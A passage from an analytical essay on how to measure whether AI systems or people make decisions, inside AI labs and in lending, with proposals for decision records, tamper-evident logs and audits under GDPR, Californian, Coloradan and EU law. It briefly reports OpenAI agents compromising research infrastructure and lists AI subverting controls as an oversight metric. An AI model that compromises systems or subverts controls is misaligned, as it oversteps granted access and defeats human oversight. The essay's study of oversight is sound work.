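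The wording of the scale gives some reason to think that decisions move from the human to the AI between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the human "still makes calls". The description of level 4 omits that phrase and has the human start with a high-level request and correct the AI if necessary. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down and fix it, Claude picks a likely cause and a remedy, and decides when the problem is solved. By the definitions in the Claude Code study, deciding when the problem is solved is a planning decision.

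However, a task that involves little decision-making, such as copying results into a spreadsheet every night, can reach level 5. A researcher who directs every step can work at level 3 while adopting Claude's view on the one choice that determines the conclusion. Most of the analysts in the farming trial did something like this. The index would rate the spreadsheet task as more automated than the analysis.

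A breakdown by type of task would help show whether Claude is making decisions. One of Epoch AI's six groups, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. If Claude led 26% of R&D overall but almost none of the work in that group, people would probably still be choosing the direction. If it led a quarter of that work too, the index would be much stronger evidence of a shift, though it would still matter how often people rejected Claude's choices.

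Anthropic also uses the phrase "one billion agent decisions". This appears to count actions, because the company describes the relevant measurement as its ability to oversee and intervene in "actions that AI agents take" on its systems. Most actions are nothing like refusing a loan, and the bank's agent made seven tool calls to refuse one. The count therefore doesn't show how many consequential decisions agents made, and a reader who took the phrase literally would badly overestimate the agents' authority.

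### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its own figures eleven days before Anthropic did. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

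For every eight-hour workday of human labour, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours. Before June, they ran for less time than the humans worked. The increase suggests that agents are doing a larger share of the work, although an agent's runtime can include long waits for tests to finish. Runtime could also increase without any change in who makes the decisions.

On 18 November, OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that they did this without human help, and reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming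 tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

Udinmwen also reports that top researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. That figure describes the very heaviest users, while September's $7,000 marks the 90th percentile, so comparing them doesn't show that heavy use tripled in three months. The heaviest users would have been spending more than $7,000 in August too.

The success figures are just as hard to compare. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The 46% is a share of all delegated tasks, successful or not, and covers shorter tasks. If agents attempted 100 of the longer tasks and succeeded at 60, 35 of them with interventions, the 25 unassisted successes would be 25% of attempts but 42% of successes. The September analysis also left out tasks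 whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could not determine. These may well include the open-ended ones, where a choice of direction matters most.

Even a perfect measure of unassisted success wouldn't show who made the decisions, because a person chose each task before handing it over. An intervention may also have little to do with who decides, as with many interruptions of Claude Code. For example, a researcher might intervene only to paste in a file path.

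### "People still set our research priorities"

OpenAI wrote in its September report that people "still set our research priorities". According to the report, staff also choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and they make the final call on expanding, halting or releasing a system. In November, the company still described humans as "central to AI development", Udinmwen reports.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by type of research work, using Epoch AI's taxonomy, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That share is weak evidence about how much agents decide, because decisions take so few tokens. The bank's AI used 800 tokens to summarise an application and five to refuse it. An agent could choose every experiment at OpenAI in a few lines a day, and the tokens spent on code to run those experiments would still far outnumber the tokens spent choosing them.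 OpenAI also reports that use grew in every category between January and August, so researchers were using agents for more planning than before, even though planning's share remained tiny.

The interventions are somewhat better evidence. If people had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded, they were at least paying attention to those tasks. This supports the narrower view that people supervise difficult work, but it isn't much evidence about priorities.

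The strongest support comes from OpenAI's decisions to pause or restrict work in July and August. On 20 July, it shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for the restricted type of model fell by 59%. This record shows the company using its authority to pause work despite visible disruption. A critic could reply that stopping an emergency is the easiest decision for people to keep making themselves. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other types of model, and OpenAI doesn't report who or what chose those new uses.

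OpenAI reports that posts fell during 2026 in one of the main internal channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical support. One team stopped holding its help sessions. Researchers who used to ask a colleague how to rescue an experiment now seem to ask an agent. Nobody gave the agents new authority, but their advice can determine a researcher's choice.

The statement is probably true of formal authority. OpenAI has not published the information needed to judge whether it is true of real authority, such as who first suggested each project, how often managers reject an agent's idea, and what researchers thought before they consulted an agent. Overload shifts real authority to subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model, and a researcher with three agents running all day has less time to look into each proposal. OpenAI could test this easily by taking the last hundred projects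 that received large amounts of computing power and tracing where each idea came from while people still remember.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

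METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

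Internal data made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from an earlier 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone with only the public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

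None of this measures whether people or agents make the decisions. A lab could double its speed because agents write code faster while people choose every experiment, or because agents choose better experiments, and the same 1.9 would fit both cases. News coverage tended to omit even METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

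Readers also can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but METR's staff wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge for themselves which is right.

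### The public version and the private one

METR's access also allowed it to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

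The public sentence was not false, and Anthropic could defend it with its own central estimate. But a reader would reasonably have imagined something like 1.3 or 1.5, and the difference mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

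METR (2026) had already objected to such evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It concluded that a survey of staff about their use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys.

It is sometimes unclear what a reported figure means. Anthropic suggested that its Mythos model made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that would mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. An employee who writes code four times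 as fast but spends most of the day on other things would be far less than four times as productive overall.

### What GovAI's researchers would measure

In March 2026, before either company published its index, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the same process. Most of the researchers were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). One of them, Joe Kwon, later co-wrote Epoch AI's taxonomy.

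Their framework centres on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More automation could widen or narrow it. Agents may make errors that people struggle to spot, and they produce more work to review. But they also leave more detailed records than human researchers do, and they can take over routine work, which gives people more time to check. Chan and colleagues therefore want to know how closely people supervise AI as well as how much it does. Five of their metrics bear directly on who decides:

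| Metric | Effort for the company | What it could reveal about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Among the easiest to start with | Whether AI takes part in the choices that matter most |
| How researchers spend their time | Among the easiest to start with | Whether people have time to review what they approve |
| Lists of AI permissions | Among the easiest to start with | What agents may do without asking |
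| Incidents of AI subverting controls | Somewhat more | Whether agents act beyond the authority people gave them |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | The most | How often errors got past human reviewers |

GovAI's metric for high-stakes decisions comes closest to the question, but neither OpenAI's September report nor Anthropic's three headline measurements include a count of such decisions. Anthropic does cover oversight and computing power, and OpenAI's November report covers where researchers spend their time and how agent use compares with labour costs. That comparison resembles another GovAI metric, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. The companies have adopted more of GovAI's framework in eight months than one might have expected, but mostly the parts about how much AI does.

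Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best in combination. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also found more defects in its work, that would be a much more serious warning than either trend alone. They suggest using surveys to measure AI's part in high-stakes decisions, but a company that asked researchers whether AI had influenced a decision would probably get too many "no" answers. In the farming trial, only 15% of analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Permission lists avoid this problem because a log can confirm them, but they record only what people delegate to AI and don't show when people defer to it.

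### What the published figures leave out

AI companies can see their own research, but their view of decisions made elsewhere is much less complete. Anthropic's Economic Index covers conversations on Claude.ai and use of the API that Anthropic sells directly. It doesn't cover use of Claude through cloud companies that resell it, which is how a large bank might well buy it. Some customers also have contracts that prevent the AI company from keeping their requests, and a bank that downloads and runs an open-weight model sends the developer nothing.

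These gaps can make the results very uncertain. Suppose a vendor can examine 70% of the decisions its model is involved in, and finds that AI decides 30% of them. AI's share of all the decisions could then be anywhere from 21% to 51%. The customers missing from the data also probably differ from the rest, because banks and hospitals have the strongest reasons to insist that nobody keeps their data.

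Definitions also change, and a new classifier had already exaggerated one trend in Anthropic's Economic Index. The problem is worse in the R&D Automation Index because Claude does the judging and Claude itself keeps changing. Epoch AI also expects to add tasks, sharpen its descriptions and rate the list again. If Anthropic adopts those revisions, it should rate one old batch of tasks under both the old and new versions and publish the difference. People are already extrapolating from Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's calculation that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, but a small change in what counts as "leads" could move that date by months.

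Companies also judge their own progress against targets they chose. OpenAI had set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it reported that "according to our measurements" it had succeeded. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the longest tasks for which it gave an intervention rate were four to eight hours. OpenAI may have other evidence, but outsiders can't check whether it met the goal.

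Commercial interest is harder to correct for because it can push reported figures up or down, so an analyst can't simply discount every vendor's numbers by the same percentage. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so figures that show agents doing a lot of difficult work are good advertising. High figures can also support a political argument. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements, connects them to an essay by Dario Amodei from the same month, which called for slowing AI development partly because AI had begun to build its successors. But a company near a safety threshold has a reason to report low figures, as does one that wants to reassure the public that humans remain in charge.

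### The companies' replies

The companies concede many of these points. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says they cover most but not all use of coding agents. It also warns that counts of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that researchers may be running more experiments partly because they have more computing power. It says that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and that it will keep doing so even without a requirement, while protecting security and proprietary information. Fortune (2026) called the September post an unusually detailed picture of how far automation had gone inside a leading lab, which seems fair, since the post included the interventions, which a company that only wanted to look good could have left out.

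Anthropic says its three measurements would give the public, outside evaluators and governments a better view of what happens inside AI labs. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor figures like these, verify safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators would have access to data and systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. With that access, they could answer several of the objections above fairly quickly by drawing 400 tasks at random from the 15,000, asking the people who did them who had made each important choice, and checking how often "leads" meant that Claude had decided.

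Some confidentiality is reasonable. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help competitors move faster, which some critics fear. Chan and colleagues accept that companies might share some metrics only with auditors or a few government officials, or report them confidentially so that a government can publish industry totals. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions in METR's report but preferred a redacted report to none. But competition is a much weaker reason to withhold the percentage of important decisions that began with an AI's suggestion than to withhold a training method, because it is difficult to see how that percentage would help a rival train a better model.

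For now, researchers have no substitute for the AI companies' cooperation. When Anthropic launched its Economic Index, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) said that only AI providers have a direct view of what people do with their tools. A bank can keep its own logs of AI use, but the claim fits research inside the labs well. Outsiders can estimate the labs' headcount and computing power from public sources, but they can't see which experiments an agent proposed, which ones a researcher rejected, or how long anyone spent reading before approving a change. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

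## What regulators could require and check

Regulators can require records from companies and ask to see the cases behind them. Several laws already depend on whether a person or a machine made a decision, so a bank may have to prove which one refused the van loan, even if nobody on its board has asked.

### When a refusal counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. It allows exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

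In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court made it harder for a bank to escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an officer. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of that factual finding.

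Regulators could therefore check the logged refusal rate among applicants with low scores. The court didn't ask what the banks would have done without the score, so its test is much easier to apply than a test of influence. But it may also classify as automated some refusals that officers would have made anyway.

The ruling is less clearly relevant when a bank's officers approve proposals from the bank's own AI. The court was partly worried about a gap between two organisations, where the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would not have been required to explain it. For a single organisation, guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are more useful. Under these guidelines, token human involvement counts as no involvement, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Permission settings would show whether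 the officer had that authority, and a record of which documents the officer opened would help show whether the review was real.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Regulators could check most of this using training records, document logs and permission settings. An officer who opened only the AI's one-page summary of the driver's forty-page file would probably not meet these requirements.

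Colorado's law starts on the same day and doesn't exempt decisions that a person reviewed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending. If the result is bad for the applicant, the bank has thirty days to explain what role the technology played. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the bank must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

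The Colorado law excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. It could therefore exclude an AI that left the driver's hospital letter out of its summary, even though the omission may have determined the outcome. The law also largely exempts organisations covered by federal health privacy law, so it probably wouldn't apply to reviews like Cigna's.

| Law | Logged fact that suggests a breach | Logged fact that helps the bank |
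|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Refusals take effect with no human action, or nearly every low score leads to one, and no exception applies | Officers open the file first and approve a fair number of low scorers |
| California | The bank treats refusals as human decisions, but officers open only the AI's output or can't change the result | Officers have training, open other evidence and have permission to change the result |
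| Colorado | The letter says an employee reviewed the case, but the system recorded the refusal before anyone opened it | The letter matches the log, and any requested review used the original documents |

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. A draft from 6 October would create a presumption that an AI output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The bank could rebut this by showing, for example, that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off or that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

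Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained officer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate AI would trigger it every time. Crenshaw argues that it also weakens the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

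Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't establish influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the bank holds nearly all of it. If the regulator had to prove what each officer would have done without the AI, it could rarely do so from ordinary logs. A bank that records officers' provisional views before showing them the AI's recommendation would have good evidence in its defence, so the presumption gives banks a reason to collect some of the most useful data.

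By contrast, EPIC, a US privacy organisation, joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger Colorado rules and testified at the October hearing.

Enforcement may begin later than January. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, the federal Justice Department moved to intervene, and a court paused enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to the National Law Review. The legal news site LawFuel reports that the pause also covers the new law. According to the site, xAI will file a request once the state finishes its rules, and the pause will last until 14 days after the court decides on that request.

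### What the EU AI Act requires firms to log

The EU AI Act regulates logging more directly. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, including those that assess an individual's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

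Article 14 requires a supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were originally due to apply to uses such as credit assessment from 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the EU AI Act's implementation. The European Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A bank should check the final dates in the EU's Official Journal.

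A log could satisfy Article 12 without showing who decided. Engineers who want to trace a fault need the inputs, the output, the model version and any error messages. They don't usually need to know whether an officer read the hospital letter. To save money, they also often keep all records of failed requests but only a small sample of records of successful ones. A shift of decisions to AI would happen mostly in successful requests, because officers stop checking a system that rarely fails.

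Six months is also too short to detect a gradual shift. A bank that wanted to compare this January with last January might have deleted last January's logs in July. Colorado requires businesses to keep records for three years after a decision, which is long enough. But the examples in its statute are version identifiers, lists of changes and documentation of measures to reduce risk, none of which would identify who refused the loan.

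The AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of who made a decision in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For these systems, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the results, and Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could extend the logging requirement to loan refusals without creating a new kind of log.

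### How securities firms report who decided

EU securities regulators have collected data on human and automated decisions since January 2018. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, an investment firm that reports a trade must identify the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision (Article 8). It must separately identify the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade, which includes choosing where to trade (Article 9).

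Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares and an algorithm chooses which exchanges to use. The firm reports the manager in one field and the algorithm in the other. If an algorithm also chose the shares, the firm enters that algorithm's code in the first field. This split is close to the distinction between planning and execution decisions, and it shows that firms can report the two separately at very large scale.

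Other fields could copy several parts of this system. Each algorithm gets a unique, lasting code, so a regulator can follow it across millions of trades. When several people share a decision, the firm must use criteria it set in advance to decide who had primary responsibility. Firms also report by the end of the next working day, which leaves them little time to make up a more favorable account after something goes wrong.

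The securities rules work partly because a trade is a well-defined event that usually leaves records at an exchange and with the other party. Regulators can compare those records with the firm's report. A loan refusal may leave no record outside the bank except a letter to the applicant. The securities rules also don't cover decisions not to trade, whereas in lending, refusals are often the decisions that most need checking.

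Another problem is that a manager who buys whatever a model recommends may still be recorded as the person who made the decision, because the manager has primary responsibility under the firm's criteria. The investment-decision field also applies only when the firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money, so it doesn't cover advice that a client accepts. A hospital or bank that copied the two fields would have a good record of who had formal authority, but it couldn't reliably tell from that record who really decided.

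### A minimal record for each decision

Six fields would cover most of what an auditor needs. The table shows how a bank might fill them in for the van loan when the AI recommends a refusal and an officer accepts it.

| Field | What to record | Van loan |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Outcomes still open, and any rule that had already settled the case | Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence; no rule settled it |
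| AI proposal | Recommendation, main reason and model version | Refuse because of the missed payment; version 4.2 |
| Authority | Who could decide, and under which permission | Officer 17, for loans up to $50,000 |
| Human action | Any view recorded first, evidence opened, changes and final action | No earlier view; opened only the summary; accepted |
| Time | When the proposal appeared, the person acted and the result took effect | 10:02:10, 10:02:19 and 10:02:20 |
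| Outcome | What happened, including any later reversal | Refused; reversed on appeal after three weeks |

An auditor could see that the officer took nine seconds and never opened the hospital letter. If the AI could act alone, the authority field would contain the delegation identifier that Mishra and Sharad recommend.

The closest official model is an August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). For each human review that an applicant requests, it would require the business to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times, the evidence available, and whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output. It would also require a written justification.

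The Colorado list has three weaknesses as a general record of who decides. It covers only reviews that applicants request, so it misses the original refusal and everyone who never requests a review. It records which evidence was available to the reviewer, but recording which evidence the reviewer opened would be more useful. And a written justification is weak evidence of independent thought, since most of the analysts in the farming trial repeated the agent's arguments as their own.

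The August draft also bars automated decision-making technology from assisting in these reviews. The rule makes sense if its purpose is to get an independent human judgement, but it would be hard to enforce against officers who use personal chatbot accounts.

Companies should also record how they adopt rules. When Cigna added a nerve test to its list, that one decision affected thousands of later claims. If a bank adopts a cut-off for missed payments, it should record which person or AI proposed it, who approved it and which alternatives they considered. Each refusal under the cut-off can then refer to that record. If somebody notices that an AI treats every blank income field as zero, the bank can record that rule in the same way.

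The minimal record should contain references to the applicant's documents, not copies. This limits the damage if someone steals the records, but the bank must then keep the documents for as long as an auditor might need them.

Applicants themselves could check some of the entries. The August draft would let people request the AI's score and recommendation for them, and the inputs it used. The driver might notice within a minute that the inputs didn't include the hospital letter, an omission that an auditor could easily miss. Crenshaw objects that disclosing scores would help fraudsters and competitors work out how a model behaves, and wants businesses to disclose only the categories of data they used. That might protect the model, but a driver who saw only "payment history" would not learn that the letter was missing.

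### Four ways to make the records credible

A regulator could rely on published totals, make the records hard to alter, inspect a random sample of cases, or station outside evaluators inside the company.

| Method | Cost | Privacy risk | How a firm could game it | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Low once records exist | Low, if small groups are hidden | Choose favourable definitions or combine serious cases with routine ones | Large shifts and unusual firms |
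| Tamper-evident logs | Low to moderate | Low if applicants' data stays elsewhere | Enter false information at the start or leave cases out | Later changes to records |
| Random audits with case access | Moderate to high | High for applicants and staff | Coach staff or tidy files before the visit | False records, missing evidence and many token reviews |
| Resident outside evaluators | Very high | Highest, and includes trade secrets | Limit access, redact findings or decide things elsewhere | Informal decisions, changed definitions and, with experiments, deference |

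Published totals are a good place to start because they let people compare firms. If one bank reports that AI decides 90% of its refusals and similar banks report 20%, a regulator knows which bank to examine. To limit gaming, the regulator should define the categories and require separate figures for refusals and renewals. But a bank that has officers click to confirm every refusal could still report that people decide all of them.

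Tamper-evident logs usually chain records together. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of each record and the hash of the record before it. Changing even one letter of an old record changes its hash and every later one. Suppose the bank sends the regulator its latest hash each evening. If it changes a March record from "system refused" to "officer refused" in June, its log will no longer match the hashes the regulator has held since March.

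The hash reveals almost nothing about the applicant if the software adds secret random text to the record before hashing it, because nobody can then guess the record and check the guess against the hash. The bank can also delete an expired record and keep only its hash. But the chain can't reveal that an entry was false from the start or that the bank never created a record. To find missing records, the regulator should compare the number of records with the bank's ledger. If the bank made 10,000 loan decisions and has 9,700 records, it has to explain the other 300.

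Random audits are the best way to find out whether the records are true. The regulator should choose the cases from the ledger after the bank has sent its hashes, so the bank can't prepare those cases in advance. Auditors can then compare each record with the agent log and the original file, and ask the officer what happened. If one record in twenty were false, a random sample of 50 would include at least one false record 92% of the time, although a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of how common false records are.

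The main obstacle is money. Auditing 400 files as long as the driver's would take more than 500 hours of reading, which would cost about $43,000 at $80 an hour. Even 50 files would cost about $5,300. Auditing 400 such files at one bank would use up nearly all of the $46,190 that Colorado appropriated to its department of law to implement the Act in the 2026–27 fiscal year. The appropriation was based on the department needing 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

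A state with a small budget could require large firms to pay for audits. But an auditor who wants the firm's business next year has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should choose both the auditor and the cases. It could focus on refusals that officers approved unusually quickly, as long as it also includes some ordinary ones. Otherwise, firms would learn to make officers wait before approving.

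Resident evaluators can notice things that are never recorded, such as a manager settling a case in the corridor or a team changing what it counts as an AI decision. They could also run experiments to detect deference, by varying the AI's recommendation on closed cases. A regulator could instead order the firm to run these experiments and audit the results, but a resident evaluator could more easily judge whether the firm ran them properly.

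This would be too expensive to justify for most lenders. Two evaluators at $200,000 a year each would add about $3.30 to the cost of each application at a bank that receives 120,000 a year. That is more than a hundred times what the AI costs per application in the earlier example. It makes much more sense at the largest banks, where US regulators have long stationed examiners, and at leading AI companies, where a single decision about training a model may involve a huge amount of money.

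CSET notes that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't focus on how far AI is automating its own development. Lawmakers could fill part of this gap by requiring AI companies to keep the six-field record for decisions to start a large training run, relax a safety restriction or release a model. These decisions would be rare enough for evaluators to examine every one. Evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusions, because outsiders may otherwise have to rely on redacted findings, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

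For most businesses, tamper-evident records and occasional random audits are probably the best value. Published totals alone are too easy to manipulate, and few firms make decisions serious enough to justify resident evaluators.

### The burden on small firms

Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses, and asks that duties begin at least twelve months after the state publishes the final rules. Wanting an estimate before imposing the cost is reasonable, even though the Chamber represents the businesses that would pay it.

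Storage costs almost nothing, since a bank with 10,000 applications a month would produce only 720 megabytes in three years at two kilobytes a record. Staff time could matter more. If an officer spent 30 seconds completing each record, 8,000 reviewed applications would take 67 hours a month. The software should therefore complete every field except the officer's own view.

If recording a rental application took five minutes, a landlord who considers 30 a year would spend two and a half hours a year on records. Finding out what the law requires and getting suitable software would be a greater burden. Regulators could reduce that burden by publishing a free form and requiring companies that sell decision-making tools to build record-keeping into them.

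California's rules generally apply only to businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no size threshold, though its August draft counts a firm's size when judging whether a human review is commercially reasonable. Colorado's approach seems better for a rule requiring firms to record who decided, because an applicant rejected by a small landlord still needs housing. But it would be fair to exempt small firms from publishing totals and to audit them less often.

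### Surveillance of staff

The minimal record would also measure workers, so an employer could use it to rank officers by speed, which would reward the ones who read least. Cigna already sent its doctors monthly counts of the cases they had handled.

Employers could replace officers' names with codes and let only auditors and a few authorised staff link the two. Managers would see results only for teams of, say, ten or more. The law could also forbid employers from using review times to set pay or quotas. These limits would make it harder for the bank to help an officer who had stopped opening files, but an exception for serious problems that an audit confirms would solve most of this problem.

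Recording less would also help. An auditor needs to know that the officer opened the hospital letter and when they decided. A regulator should say that audits don't require recordings of the officer's screen or webcam, or cautious employers may collect both.

### The incentive for token review

A law that applies only when no human is involved encourages firms to add a human as cheaply as possible. California's definition partly guards against this by requiring the reviewer to understand and analyse the output, but a firm can still aim for the least review that would satisfy an inspector. If inspectors check whether reviewers opened the file, a manager can tell them to open every file. If inspectors also check review times, the manager can have the software disable the "approve" button for the first two minutes.

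Colorado's approach creates less of this incentive, because a bank can't escape the law by adding a click. But as Crenshaw argues, the bank may have less reason to pay for careful review if it has the same duties however carefully its staff review decisions. Letting the bank rebut the presumption restores some of that reason, but only if the regulator accepts evidence of real review and rejects evidence that someone just clicked.

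Regulators could avoid much of the problem by testing how well reviewers perform. A bank that claims its officers catch the AI's mistakes could show how many known errors, chosen by auditors, they caught on closed cases. Officers who wait two minutes without reading would do badly. The test would still miss deference to the AI on cases with more than one defensible answer.

The law should also avoid penalizing organizations for admitting that AI decided. If a bank faces heavy duties when it writes "AI refused under the manager's standing permission" and almost none when it writes "officer refused", it will probably pay officers to click to confirm the AI's refusals. The duties should depend on what the applicant stands to lose, whichever entry the bank makes. The bank would then have much less reason to lie about who decided, and could spend the officers' time on the cases where they are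 most likely to change the result.
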